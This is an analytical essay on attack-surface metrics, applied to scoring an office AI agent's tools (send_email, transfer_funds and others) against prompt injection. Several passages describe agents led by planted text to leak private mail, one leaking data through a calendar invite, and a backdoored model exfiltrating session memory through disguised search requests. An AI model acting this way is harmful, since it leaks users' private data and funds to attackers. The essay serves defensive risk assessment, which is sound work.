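Three successive versions of the component scored 4,649, 4,687 and 5,298.44. The second contains every method of the first and four more, so its score had to be higher. Those four methods raise a plain count by 6% but the weighted score by less than 1%. In the third version SAP turned a public interface into an internal one, which lowers the score, but new features raised it by more. The measurements show that the method works on a large Java program, but not that customers who installed the third version ran a greater risk.

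### Bulletins, administrators and patches

In their 2011 work, Manadhata and Wing tried to validate the metric in three ways. They first drew 202 observations from 110 Microsoft security bulletins, which describe flaws and rate their severity. The ratings rose with the privilege an attacker gains and fell with the access rights an attacker needs, as they should if privilege is a good sign of damage and access rights are a good sign of effort.

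I would expect this result even if the metric were useless for predicting attacks.

Microsoft staff who rate a flaw already consider how much control an attacker gains and whether the attacker has to log in first. The study therefore compares two expert judgements based on similar reasoning, and neither measures actual harm. The bulletins also cover only resources in which someone had found a flaw, so they can't show whether resources with high ratios attract more attacks than those with low ones.

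Manadhata and Wing also surveyed 20 Linux administrators about the choices behind the metric. Not all of them agreed, and the disagreement was about channels and data items. For those same parts of the metric, the mail server measurements gave every protocol and file type the same damage value. Twenty opinions are weak evidence, though administrators do see which machines run into problems.

The study of patches uses real changes to real programs. A patch that closes a security hole lowers the risk, so if the metric tracks risk, such a patch should often lower the measurement too. Of the patches that Manadhata and Wing considered relevant, 8 of 12 for the Firefox browser and 7 of 10 for the file-transfer server ProFTPD lowered the measurement.

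The measurement fell for 15 of the 22 relevant patches, but there was no comparison group. Without knowing how often ordinary updates that fix no security hole also lower the measurement, we can't tell how strongly this result supports the metric. The result also depends heavily on which patches count as relevant, because programmers can fix many flaws by correcting a faulty check inside a method, which leaves the method's privilege and access rights unchanged and so doesn't lower the measurement.

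All three studies take the list of resources as given, but that list may be incomplete. Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2022), in *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces*, studied published vulnerability reports and found many components that earlier models omit. Omitting a component gives it a weight of zero, even if the analyst grades the others carefully.

Theisen, in *Reusing Stack Traces*, uses crash data to approximate the attack surface, so that developers can decide where to look for vulnerabilities first. When a program crashes, the system can save a stack trace, a record of which functions were running at that moment. The traces come from actual use, so they can include code that nobody thought to list as part of the attack surface, but they don't measure how much damage an attacker could do there.

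### How few flaws attackers use

None of this work scored a group of systems and then counted the attacks on them. Nayak, Marino and colleagues wrote in *Some vulnerabilities are different than others* (2014) that, to their knowledge, nobody had evaluated attack surfaces in the field. Their data on real attacks came from nearly 300 million reports by security software on more than six million computers over four years. The reports record attempts that the software blocked, so they don't measure how often attacks succeeded.

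Attackers had exploited only about 15% of the known vulnerabilities in Windows, Internet Explorer, Microsoft Office and Adobe Reader combined, and no more than 35% in any one product. Attacks were also spread very unevenly across vulnerabilities. The Windows flaw that the Conficker worm used drew 17.9 million attacks, while the next most attacked Windows flaw drew about 56,000.

Severity ratings would not have revealed how widely the number of attacks varied among the ten most attacked Windows flaws. All ten were rated 9.3 or 10 out of 10, but the number of attacks on each ranged from 93 to 17.9 million.

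Nayak and colleagues also defined an "exercised attack surface", the number of different vulnerabilities that attackers try on a machine in a month. Among machines with only one of three applications, the average was 0.028 for Adobe Reader, 0.00125 for Internet Explorer and 0.00002 for Office. Reader's average is more than a thousand times that of Office, a far wider spread than grades from 1 to 5 can express. The machines' owners may have differed in other ways, but probably not enough to explain a gap that large.

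The same data allow a rough test of switching features off. Owners who did not need the vulnerable component could have disabled it for six of the ten most attacked Windows flaws. This would have prevented 67.3% of the attacks on the ten flaws if Conficker is excluded, but less than 1% if it is included, because Conficker's flaw was in a component that owners could not switch off.

Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on whether an owner is more worried about the variety of attacks or their total number. Disabling unused components reduces the variety a good deal but hardly reduces the total, unless the disabled components include the one with the flaw that attackers are all using.

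Microsoft dropped several older technologies from Internet Explorer 7, partly to reduce its attack surface, according to *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces* by Dumitraș, one of the researchers behind the field study. Attackers exploited 73 vulnerabilities in version 6, or 17% of those known, and 36 in version 7, or 13%. Version 7 also introduced a sandbox, which confines malicious code so that it can do less harm, and Dumitraș acknowledges that the effects of such measures are hard to separate.

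Allodi (2015), in *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation*, looked more closely at the unevenness. He left out vulnerabilities that nobody had attacked and asked how 75.7 million attacks divided among the 374 that remained:

| Software | Share of attacks on the top 5% of exploited vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Office and similar programs | 94.4% |
| Windows | 91.3% |
| Browsers | 68.2% |
| Plugins, such as Flash Player | 24% |

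The often-repeated figure that 5% of vulnerabilities account for 95% of attacks therefore holds only for some software, and plugins are a clear exception. Allodi suggests that users may seldom update software that runs in the background, so attackers keep targeting its old flaws.

His explanation for the general pattern is that attackers avoid unnecessary work. An attacker who already has a reliable way into a large number of machines gains little from developing another. The record for QuickTime, Apple's media player, fits this, since a second attack became common only after the first had sharply declined. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* reports

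 of the same habit that attackers reuse their exploits for almost two years before replacing them on a large scale. According to the same 2018 paper, the exploit kits that criminals sell to one another drive millions of attacks with only three or four exploits each.

Attacks that use flaws unknown to the software's maker are also concentrated on a few flaws. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) cites a study of 20 such flaws, in which two accounted for millions of attacks, one for about twenty thousand, and the rest for a few dozen.

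These patterns don't fit Manadhata and Wing's definition of effort well, because it counts the access rights an attacker needs, and those stay the same from one year to the next. The attackers in Allodi's data seem to respond to the work of building a new attack, which drops to almost nothing once someone puts a reliable exploit on sale. Their choice of target also depends on the alternatives, since a weak point can go unused for years while an easier one remains open elsewhere.

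Allodi's data come mostly from consumers' computers and from untargeted attacks. An attacker targeting one particular company may spend months on a flaw that nobody else uses, and would barely show up in these counts.

### Damage and effort in recorded attacks

The closest independent test of weighing damage against effort comes from Allodi and Massacci (2017), in *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity*. They used two grades from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's standard way of rating flaws from 0 to 10. *Impact* grades the damage a flaw allows, and *access complexity* grades how hard it is to exploit. They compared the flaws that attackers had used with all the flaws in the US national database:

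| Difficulty | Damage | Share of exploited flaws | Share of all flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 18.09% | 11.80% |
| Low | Medium | 22.55% | 30.43% |
| Low | Low | 16.60% | 22.90% |
| Medium | High | 32.50% | 7.65% |
| Medium | Medium | 3.60% | 7.69% |
| Medium | Low | 2.43% | 14.83% |

The remaining flaws, about 4% of the exploited ones and 5% of the total, are hard to exploit.

Damage strongly affects which flaws of medium difficulty attackers exploit. Those that allow high damage are over four times as common among exploited flaws as in the database, while those that allow little damage are a sixth as common. The level of damage matters much less for easy flaws. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) explains this as a return on investment, in which attackers put in extra work only when the reward is high but will use an easy flaw more or less regardless of what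 they gain.

This supports the idea behind the damage-effort ratio, that attackers accept more effort in return for more damage, but it does not support simply dividing damage by effort. That calculation ranks an easy flaw above a harder one that does the same damage, yet high-damage flaws of medium difficulty are more overrepresented than equally damaging easy ones. The number of attacks fits the ratio better, since easy, high-damage flaws drew the most attacks.

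Allodi and Massacci then built their own score by grading damage and ease of exploitation on scales up to 10 and multiplying the logarithm of the damage grade by the ease grade. An easily exploited flaw with high impact gets log₁₀(10) × 10 = 10, and one of medium difficulty with the same impact gets 7. The logarithm makes damage count for less. Raising the damage grade from 3 to 10 roughly doubles the score, while raising the ease grade from 2 to 10 multiplies it by five.

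The test treated the score as a rule for deciding which flaws to patch. Each rule's result was the share of exploited flaws among those it selected minus the share among those it did not select. A rule that selected flaws at random would get a result of about zero.

| Rule | Flaws to patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 4 or more | 13,715 | 23.2 points |
| Low difficulty only | 7,552 | 13.0 points |
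| Low or medium difficulty | 13,952 | 5.2 points |
| High combined score | 8,308 | 26.8 points |

The combined score does about twice as well as low difficulty alone. It does only slightly better than the CVSS threshold that the payment card industry uses, but it requires about 40% fewer patches.

The score is much worse at predicting how many attacks a flaw will draw. Among 408 flaws that attackers had used at least once, it rated 329 as high. Only 70 of these had drawn more than 100,000 attacks, and 197 had drawn no more than 1,000. It did miss only 16 of the 86 most heavily used flaws. A score like this can produce a shortlist, but someone still has to work out which items on it matter.

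Allodi and Massacci graded known flaws, whereas Manadhata and Wing grade exposed resources before anyone has found a flaw in them. Access complexity is also a broader measure of effort than the access rights a method requires. Allodi and Massacci's result therefore supports considering damage and effort together, but supports the attack surface metric only indirectly. On ordinary software, the metric was useful to developers for comparing versions of one product and finding methods that strangers can call and that run with too much privilege, but buyers did not have good reason to trust it to predict which of two products attackers would hit harder.

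## A worked application: scoring an office agent's tools

Suppose a company gives each employee an office agent with six tools: search_web, read_email, create_draft, send_email, delete_file and transfer_funds. The agent works in the employee's mailbox and file store and can pay suppliers from a company account. It asks the employee to confirm before deleting a file or moving money, but uses the other four without asking.

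### Matching the agent to the metric

The agent's tools take the place of methods. Under Manadhata and Wing's definitions, read_email and search_web are direct entry points, and create_draft, send_email, delete_file and transfer_funds are direct exit points.

Under a strict reading of the definitions, nearly every tool is both an entry point and an exit point. search_web is also an exit point because it passes the query to another company. send_email is also an entry point because the mail server answers each outgoing message with a confirmation or an error. The owner therefore still has to judge which tools mainly let an attacker's text in and which mainly let the attacker act.

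Files and mailboxes best match the metric's untrusted data items, and an inbox that accepts mail from strangers is a clear case. The agent's memory, the notes it keeps between sessions, fits less well because an outsider can't write to it directly and has to get the agent to save the planted text. Dehghantanha and Homayoun still list writable memory as a way to attack an agent, since an attack stored there outlasts the session.

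Channels are harder to score. The agent's connections to servers fit the formal definition, but a mail server opens a socket and waits for strangers to connect, while the agent itself connects to servers its owner chose. Planted text arrives through the mail provider along with everything else, so the owner can learn little about the attacker's effort from the connection's access rights.

Counting connections is more useful against someone who tampers with a server or its traffic. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists the transport between agent and server as one of four attack surfaces, along with the servers, the tool interface, and the combinations that arise when one task uses several servers and tools.

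The tool interface includes the tools' descriptions, which a language model reads before calling a tool. They have no close equivalent in ordinary software, where a program calls a method without reading its documentation. A description from an outside server can carry planted text, as an email can, so an owner should count it as an untrusted data item.

Damage and effort are the hardest parts of the metric to fit to these tools. All six tools use the employee's account, so privilege can't distinguish how much damage each could do. The grades here instead depend on what each tool can do, a substitution in the spirit of SAP's list of feared attacks. Effort originally meant the access rights an attacker needs to call a method, but here the agent, not the attacker, calls the tools, using rights it already has.

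The attacker needs a way to put text in front of the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider this a minimal requirement, since it takes only the ability to supply input or host a web page. They also advise operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. On that assumption, an attacker needs only planted text to trigger a tool that runs without confirmation. If the tool requires confirmation, the attacker must also fool the employee.

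### Scoring the six tools

A tool gets a damage grade of 1 if it has no lasting effect and reads nothing private, 3 if it reads private material or makes a reversible change, and 5 if its effect is irreversible or reaches outsiders. The effort grade is 1 if planted text alone can trigger the tool and 3 if the user must also confirm.

| Tool | Harm an attacker could do with it | Damage | Effort | Ratio |
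|---|---|---|---|---|
| search_web | Waste time on misleading results | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| read_email | Bring private mail into the model's input | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| create_draft | Leave a false draft that the employee can delete | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| send_email | Send private text to a stranger | 5 | 1 | 5.00 |
| delete_file | Destroy a file for good | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |
| transfer_funds | Pay the attacker | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |

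The total is 15.33, and send_email contributes about a third of it. That seems right, because only the model's own judgement can stop planted text from causing an outgoing message. If the company required confirmation for send_email too, the tool's ratio would fall to 1.67 and the total to 12.00. Removing the tool would lower the total only a little further, to 10.33, and employees would lose something they use every day.

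Some of these grades depend on details that aren't clear from a tool's name. The damage grade of 1 for search_web is right only if the tool just sends queries to a search engine. If it can also open any web address the model writes, an attacker can get the model to put private text into an address on the attacker's site. The damage grade then becomes 5 and the total becomes 19.33.

delete_file gets a 5 on the assumption that nobody can restore the file. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* classifies deletion as irreversible in its test workspace because the file store there has no restore operation. In a company with a working recycle bin, the grade would be 3 and the ratio 1.00.

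For send_email, *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* considers who receives each message, since a note to oneself does not reach an outsider. An owner who scores tools before the agent runs can't know the recipient, so they have to assume the worst one. In one run in the paper, the agent got the attacker's text out without send_email by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. A calendar tool that can invite strangers therefore deserves a 5, though a grader might give it a 3 because people can cancel events.

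Graders also disagree about the grades themselves. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three AI systems graded 6,108 tools on a five-level risk scale, using only each tool's name and description. All three gave the same grade to 84.4% of the tools in a collection with standardised descriptions, but to only 45.7% in a more varied collection with vaguer descriptions.

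A human expert then graded 150 of the tools without seeing the final grades. The expert's grade matched the final grade exactly for 60% of the tools and was within one level for 77.3%. For the other tools, about 34, the two grades were at least two levels apart. Most of these tools had vague descriptions of their access to personal, financial or health data, and the expert tended to give them the riskier grade.

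The read_email tool has that kind of access. A grader who thinks that reading does no harm until something leaves the company would give it a 1, and *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* similarly places all 14 read-only tools in its workspace at the bottom of its scale. A grader who thinks of password resets and medical letters might give it a 5. The read_email tool could therefore tie for last or first among the six tools, depending on the grader.

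### Why moving money ranks below reading mail

With the grades in the table, transfer_funds scores 1.67 and read_email scores 3.00. Removing read_email would therefore lower the total more than removing transfer_funds, but few companies would accept advice to remove the email tool and let the agent keep moving money.

Manadhata and Wing's rule for ranking resources without numbers doesn't cover this pair, because the transfer does more damage but also takes more effort. Of the 15 pairs among the six tools, the rule ranks seven and treats two as ties. Each of the other six pairs a tool that needs confirmation with search_web, read_email or create_draft, and the order within each pair depends entirely on the chosen numbers.

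Dividing damage by effort ranks transfer_funds above read_email only if damage rises by a larger factor than effort. Between read_email and transfer_funds, damage rises from 3 to 5, a factor of 1.67, while effort rises from 1 to 3, a factor of 3. If its effort grade stays at 3, transfer_funds needs a damage grade above 9 to outrank read_email and above 15 to outrank sending mail. If its damage grade stays at 5, transfer_funds outranks read_email only when the effort of getting a confirmation is graded below 1.67.

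The low rank may be right. If employees check the payee and the amount every time, planted text may almost never lead to a payment, and reading mail may be the larger risk. But grading the effort at 3 means treating confirmation as cutting the danger to a third, whatever the tool and however tired the employee. If employees click "yes" to everything, the effort is effectively 1. Both transfer_funds and delete_file then score 5.00, the same as send_email, and the total rises to 22.00.

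Other agents will have the same problem, because owners tend to require confirmation for the tools they fear most. Damage and effort then rise together, so dividing damage by effort moves the most dangerous tools towards the middle of the list.

The ranking from a weighted sum depends less on the exact weights when the parts of the sum rise together. *SkillVetBench* (2026) scores skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities, on five dimensions of risk with weights of 1.5 or 2. Malicious skills that score high on one dimension tend to score high on the others, so moderate changes to the weights leave the ranking stable. The damage-effort ratio lacks this stability because a high effort grade cancels a high damage grade.

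### Wider scales, separate grades and real units

Widening the damage scale doesn't fix this ranking if the steps stay even. On an evenly spaced scale that starts at 1, the three grades are 1, 1 + g and 1 + 2g, where g is the gap. The top grade is always less than twice the middle one, however large g is. Since confirmation divides the top grade by 3, no such scale can put transfer_funds above read_email. Manadhata and colleagues varied only the size of even gaps in their sensitivity analysis, so their advice to choose medium gaps for damage doesn't solve this problem.

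The top grade has to be more than three times the middle one. The weights of 0, 1 and 4 in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* meet this condition, as do grades of 1, 10 and 100. With grades of 1, 10 and 100, send_email scores 100, transfer_funds and delete_file score 33.33, and read_email and create_draft score 10.

This fixes one comparison, but the total becomes 187.67 and send_email now makes up more than half of it. A lost file still gets the same grade as a payment of any size. The company would also have to defend the claim that sending mail to outsiders does ten times as much damage as reading mail, which is harder than defending the ranking alone.

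Another remedy is to stop dividing. An owner can sort the tools by damage and use effort only to break ties:

1. send_email (damage 5, effort 1)
2. transfer_funds and delete_file (damage 5, effort 3)
3. read_email and create_draft (damage 3, effort 1)
4. search_web (damage 1, effort 1)

Renumbering the grades doesn't change this order as long as they stay in sequence. The order has its own bias, since a payment tool behind five separate approvals would still rank above a mail reader with none. That seems a reasonable error when deciding which tools to examine first. The order also keeps both grades visible, so the owner can see that transfer_funds is dangerous and that its place depends on a confirmation somebody ought to test.

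Heumann, Keller and Türpe also kept the parts separate when they adapted the attack surface metric to web applications in *Quantifying the Attack Surface of a Web Application*. They recorded 22 numbers for each site, covering such things as file uploads, scripts, cookies and user accounts, then took the square root of the sum of their squares to get a single score.

A research group's website of mostly static pages scored 16.83, and two document management systems scored 16.98 each. The scores are nearly equal, but most of the website's score came from scripts and other active content, while most of the document systems' scores came from file uploads and user accounts. Heumann and colleagues call the single score a "lossy compression" and recommend comparing the full lists when the details matter. They chose their weights by judgement, as in this example, and wanted later versions to use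 empirically supported weights.

A third possibility is to measure damage in real units. Tamimi, Oksuz and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems*, adapted the metric to computers that control physical equipment. They multiply impact by exposure. For a power grid, impact can be the megawatts of customer demand that an attack would leave unmet.

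The exposure of a connection is 1/(1 + t), where t is the number of protection points. For example, strong encryption earns 3 points, and a wired connection earns 1 more than a wireless one. The maximum is 10, so full protection divides the impact by 11. A connection through which an attacker could cut off 22 megawatts would count as 22 with no protection and as 2 with full protection. The impact now has a physical meaning, but the protection points are still a matter of judgement.

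Tamimi and colleagues take the impact of a compromised program to be the combined impact of all the data its privileges let it reach, not just the data it normally handles. This approach also suits agents, where it would mean grading a tool by everything its credential permits.

Money is the natural unit of damage for the office agent, and Manadhata and Wing's framework allows it. Suppose the bank limits transfers to $50,000 a day, and rebuilding a deleted file takes two hours of work at $100 an hour. Dividing by the effort grade of 3 gives transfer_funds a score of 16,667 and delete_file a score of 67. Both tools scored 1.67 before, but transfer_funds now scores 250 times as high as delete_file.

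Measuring damage in money also lets the owner's sensible precautions lower the score. Reducing the daily limit to $500 would cut the score for transfers to 167, but on the scale of 1, 3 and 5 the limit has no effect.

The read_email and send_email tools are hard to score in money because there is no agreed price for a leaked email. They are also hard to score by recovery time. Staff might restore a file in an hour and recover a payment in a week, but they can't undo a disclosure once a stranger has read the message. A company could score files and payments in money and grade disclosure separately, but it would again have to report more than one number.

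### Published scores for whole agents

Two published proposals resemble the attack surface metric but rate a whole AI system rather than its individual tools. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics* cites Manadhata and Wing and proposes a "capability surface area" for AI. It rates a system from 1 to 4 on intelligence, autonomy, privilege, scope, connectivity and persistence, then either multiplies the six ratings or takes a weighted sum.

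Ozzie Gooen wrote the Delegation Risk Framework over a few days with substantial help from Claude, Anthropic's language model. He describes its formulas and numbers in *About This Site* as illustrative and not validated, so the framework is best read as a sketch.

Multiplying the ratings instead of adding them can greatly change how two agents compare. Suppose one agent has ratings of 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1, and another has 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. With equal weights, both sums are 15. The products are 64 and 216, so multiplication makes the second agent look more than three times as risky. Gooen says the choice depends on whether the dimensions are independent. They often aren't, since an agent with administrator rights usually has a wide scope too.

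The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) always multiplies. The Alliance is a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, and it designed this score for companies that buy AI products or run their own. The formula is:

System risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the company depends on the system, and autonomy is how far the system acts without approval. Permission is what the system can read, write or run, and impact is the greatest plausible harm from a single bad event. The Delegation Risk Framework rates each factor from 1 to 4 and multiplies the ratings, giving a score from 1 to 256. Scores up to 6 are low risk, 7 to 24 are medium, and 25 or more are high.

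The Alliance's own account mentions a five-point scale but gives values only for low (1), medium (2) and high (3). Its example of a high-risk system, an agent that can change access policies on live systems, has ratings of 3, 2, 3 and 3 and a score of 48, but the ratings multiply to 54. The Alliance had given the same score two weeks earlier in *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025). Either number is high risk under the cut-offs above, but a company comparing two products needs correct arithmetic.

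Multiplying by autonomy has much the same effect as dividing by effort. An agent that acts freely gets a 4 and one that needs approval for everything gets a 1, which produces the same 4-to-1 ratio as dividing the rest of the score by an effort of 1 or 4. This causes the same problem as with transfer_funds. On Gooen's scale, an agent with administrator rights that asks before every action (4 × 1) ties with a read-only agent that never asks (1 × 4), if their other ratings are equal.

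The Alliance's formula also counts some things twice. It defines impact as the worst plausible harm *given* the permissions and autonomy the company has granted. Taking away an agent's right to make payments therefore lowers the permission rating, and probably the impact rating too. If both fall from 4 to 2, that single change cuts the score to a quarter. This may usefully encourage companies to restrict permissions, but it makes the size of the drop hard to interpret.

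The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to keep the four ratings alongside their product, because two systems with the same score can be risky for different reasons. It also recommends rescoring a system after any material change. It gives an agent that sorts an inbox and drafts replies as an example of low risk, because the user will probably notice a bad draft. That reasoning would no longer hold if someone gave the agent send_email.

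*Recursive Governance*, which supplied the tool weights of 0.5 to 5 described earlier, mixes multiplication with addition. The full formula in *Recursive Governance* is:

Risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. The tool score can't exceed 20. The office agent's six tools score 19 in total: 1 for search_web, 0.5 for read_email, 2.5 for create_draft and 5 for each of the other three.

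Now suppose the company makes the agent ask before every action, so that its autonomy is 1. Even with the maximum impact of 10, *Recursive Governance* gives it a risk of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 19 = 13.6, which is in the lowest of the three tiers (below 15.2). The Alliance's formula gives 36, which is high risk, using plausible ratings of 3 for criticality, 1 for autonomy, 4 for permission and 3 for impact.

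This disagreement comes from the cut-offs. The Alliance's high tier starts at about a tenth of the maximum score, while the top tier in *Recursive Governance* starts at three-quarters. The agent scores a higher share of the maximum in *Recursive Governance* (36%) than under the Alliance's scoring (14%).

Both formulas also give the whole agent a single autonomy rating, which cannot record that the original office agent asks before using two of its tools but not the other four. An owner using either formula would learn that more supervision lowers the score, but would have to go back to the individual tools to find that send_email most needs a confirmation.

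## Theoretical limits of adding up tool scores

In a sum, a tool adds the same amount whatever other tools the agent has. send_email accounts for 5.00 of the office agent's total of 15.33, and it would add 5.00 to the total of an agent with no other tools. This makes totals easy to work out, but the harm an attacker can do with a tool often depends on the agent's other tools.

### Tools that are dangerous together

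Two smaller agents can be built from the same set of tools. A "mail reader" has search_web, read_email and send_email, while a "draft writer" has search_web, create_draft and send_email. With the earlier ratios, both total 9 (1 + 3 + 5). An attacker who plants text in a web page can try to make either agent send an email, but only the mail reader can include the employee's private mail in it.

Even with better grades for each tool, adding up the scores can misstate an agent's risk, because some harms require two tools together. Consider only the harm of leaking private mail. An agent with read_email but no way to send anything out can't do this harm, so read_email should weigh 0 on its own. So should send_email in an agent that can't read mail. The two weights add up to 0, but an agent with both tools can leak private mail. Giving both tools high weights would make agents with just one of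 them look too dangerous.

In an ordinary program, most pairs of methods never exchange data, but an agent's model can pass any tool's output to any other tool. Six tools allow 30 such connections, counting each direction separately, and 40 tools allow 1,560.

This is why nearly every tool is an indirect entry point in Manadhata and Wing's sense. Their mail server measurements left out such entry points, but including them would not help here, because the office agent's total already covers all six tools and omits only the connections between them.

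Spera (2026) proves a general version of this in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. The model has a list of capabilities and a list of rules by which certain capabilities together produce another. An agent's closure is everything it has after the rules are applied until they add nothing new. The agent is safe if its closure contains nothing from a list of forbidden outcomes. Suppose leaks are forbidden, and the only rule is that reading private mail and sending to strangers together produce a leak. An agent with only one of these capabilities is safe, but an agent with both is not.

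Spera concedes that the counterexample is deliberately tiny and that security researchers have studied this kind of escalation for decades. The result still matters to owners, because approving each tool separately does not guarantee that an agent with all of them is safe.

Spera also examined 900 recorded runs from two public collections of multi-tool tasks. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed several capabilities at once. The runs were ordinary tasks rather than attacks, so the figure shows that tools often work in combination but doesn't measure how often those combinations are dangerous.

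The tools needed for a data leak are easy to find separately. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) identified 121 MCP servers with a tool that takes in outside content, 149 with one that reaches private data, and 89 with one that has network access. An owner can install one server of each kind, and a score for any single server would not reflect the risk of a leak from the combination.

Even two tools that only read data can leak it when combined. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies agents that have both session memory and web search, a pairing it describes as common. The attacker has trained hidden behaviour into the model, so the attack needs no planted text. The model looks up what the user said earlier and sends it to the attacker's server in requests disguised as ordinary retrieval. The server's replies then prompt the model to gather more.

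Under the office agent's rules, a web tool that can contact any address gets a damage grade of 5. But it would get the same grade in an agent with nothing private to send, so the grade describes the web tool combined with another tool that can read private data.

Some combinations work more slowly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a "cross-tool pivot", in which an attacker uses one tool to set up the use of another. For example, a tool that runs code writes a file, and a file reader later loads it into the model's input. The attack is hard to detect because each step looks harmless.

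### One tool that does everything

Suppose the company replaces all six tools with a command shell that, without asking the employee, runs any command the model writes. The shell has a damage grade of 5 and an effort grade of 1, so it scores 5, and the total falls from 15.33 to 5.

With the employee's credentials, however, the shell can do everything the six tools could, as well as install programs and change settings. Shell commands may also bypass the old confirmations, which were attached to delete_file and transfer_funds, because a command that contacts the bank's service directly uses neither tool.

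Part of the problem is that the scale stops at 5, the score for sending an email, so no tool can be rated as more damaging. The six tools the shell replaces total 22 when confirmations have no effect, so the shell would need a score of 22 to match them. Even that score would not count what the shell can do that the six tools could not.

Adding up tool scores can just as easily overstate an agent's damage potential. If a developer splits send_email into separate tools for replying, forwarding and writing a new message, the total rises by 10, even though the agent can't do anything new.

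The harm a shell can do depends on the command it runs and the credentials it can reach. In a sealed environment with no network and no passwords, a shell can damage little beyond that environment. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat narrowly scoped credentials as a main safeguard for tools that connect to outside services.

A tool with a narrow name can also be general in practice if its code fails to check its inputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite research that found 19 flaws in 11 agent frameworks through which an attacker could run code. An owner who grades such a tool by its description will set the grade far too low.

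One remedy is to grade a general tool by everything its credential permits, as Tamimi and colleagues did for programs that control physical equipment. This requires an inventory of what each credential gives access to, which many companies probably don't have.

The other remedy is to avoid general tools. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends narrow tools, each with a declared scope, inputs, outputs, side effects and risk level. Narrow tools are easier to score because their arguments have less effect on what they do. However, when scores are added up, a developer can get a lower total by replacing several narrow tools with one general tool.

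### One very dangerous tool among many harmless ones

Manadhata and Wing set aside a lopsided example in which system A has 1,000 entry points, each with a damage-effort ratio of 1, and system B has one entry point with a ratio of 999. A's attack surface measures 1,000 and B's measures 999, yet A seems safer.

Manadhata and Wing attribute the problem to what risk analysts call an extreme event, one with far worse consequences than the others. A known remedy, the partitioned multiobjective risk method, assesses extreme losses separately from ordinary ones. They mention it but don't build it into their metric, because they expect similar systems to have comparable ratios.

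This is a fair assumption for mail servers, where the highest ratio of any method was 5 in Courier and 4 in Cyrus. But two office agents that do the same job can differ by one payment tool, and an owner can add such a tool by connecting one more server. The harm an agent's tools can do also varies much more. When damage was measured in dollars, transfer_funds scored 250 times as high as delete_file in the same agent.

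An agent can also do extreme damage with a modest tool by calling it repeatedly. A tool that pays at most $500 per call, with no daily limit, can move $50,000 in 100 calls, but a sum over tools counts that tool only once.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a measure that does count repetition, called cost-exploit susceptibility:

CES = E[c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(a_T)]

Here a₁ to a_T are the agent's actions over T steps while an attacker pursues some strategy, c is the cost of an action, and E is the average over many runs. The cost is meant to cover things such as computing time and paid calls to outside services, but payments would fit too. To estimate the average, someone has to attack the agent many times, and the result holds only for the strategies they tried.

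### Tools that protect

Suppose the company adds check_recipient, which checks whether an address belongs to a known customer or supplier. It reads nothing private and changes nothing, so it scores 1 and the total rises to 16.33. Removing it would lower the total, but the agent might then send more mail to strangers.

In ordinary software, too, security features can make an operating system more secure even while enlarging its attack surface, as Nayak and colleagues point out. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, warn that uninstalling security software shrinks the attack surface without necessarily improving security. Dumitraș reports that attackers exploited a smaller share of known flaws after Adobe Reader 10 introduced a sandbox, although a sandbox is extra code. Other changes in that release may account for some of the decrease.

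It is reasonable to give a protective tool some weight. A scanner that opens attachments has to read hostile files, and an attacker may find a flaw in the scanner. But the sum doesn't account for the protection the tool provides.

How much check_recipient helps depends on what triggers it. If the model chooses when to call it, an attacker can plant text that gets the model to skip the check. If the surrounding software runs it before every outgoing message, an attacker also needs an approved address. The owner could then raise the effort grade of send_email from 1 to 3, which would lower its ratio from 5.00 to 1.67 and the total, including the new tool, to 13.00. That total is sensible, but only because the owner worked out which tool the check protects and regraded it.

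Giving a recipient check a negative weight would be a mistake, although it looks simpler. It would lower the total even for an agent that can't send mail, where the check does nothing, and it would let an owner cancel out a payment tool's score by adding enough checks.

The benefits of protective tools, like the dangers of other tools, can't simply be added up, because protective tools overlap. Pendleton and colleagues describe a measure of relative detection power, the share of all attacks in a test that a new defence detects and the existing defences miss. Suppose a recipient check stops 60 of 100 test attacks and a content filter stops 50, including 45 that the check already stops. Adding the filter stops only five more attacks.

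### Taking the highest score

An owner could use the highest ratio instead of the sum. System B would then score 999 and system A would score 1, which correctly ranks B as more dangerous. Harmless tools could no longer add up to a dangerous total, and replacing the six tools with a shell would leave the score at 5 instead of cutting it by two-thirds.

If each tool has a single grade on an ordinal scale, comparing agents by their highest grade also has an advantage, because renumbering the grades without changing their order can't change which agent ranks higher.

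Scoring an agent by its highest-scoring tool loses detail. An agent with one unconfirmed tool at the top grade scores the same as an agent with ten. Removing delete_file from the office agent doesn't change its score, so a developer gets no credit for it. When two agents' highest scores are equal, comparing their second-highest scores, then their third-highest and so on, would restore some of this detail.

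The mail reader and the draft writer each have tools scored 5, 3 and 1, so any formula that uses only the scores gives both agents the same result, whether it adds the scores, multiplies them or picks the largest.

### Scoring combinations

An alternative is to score combinations of tools. Scoring each pair would account for the risk of combining read_email with send_email, but the work grows quickly. Forty tools form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three.

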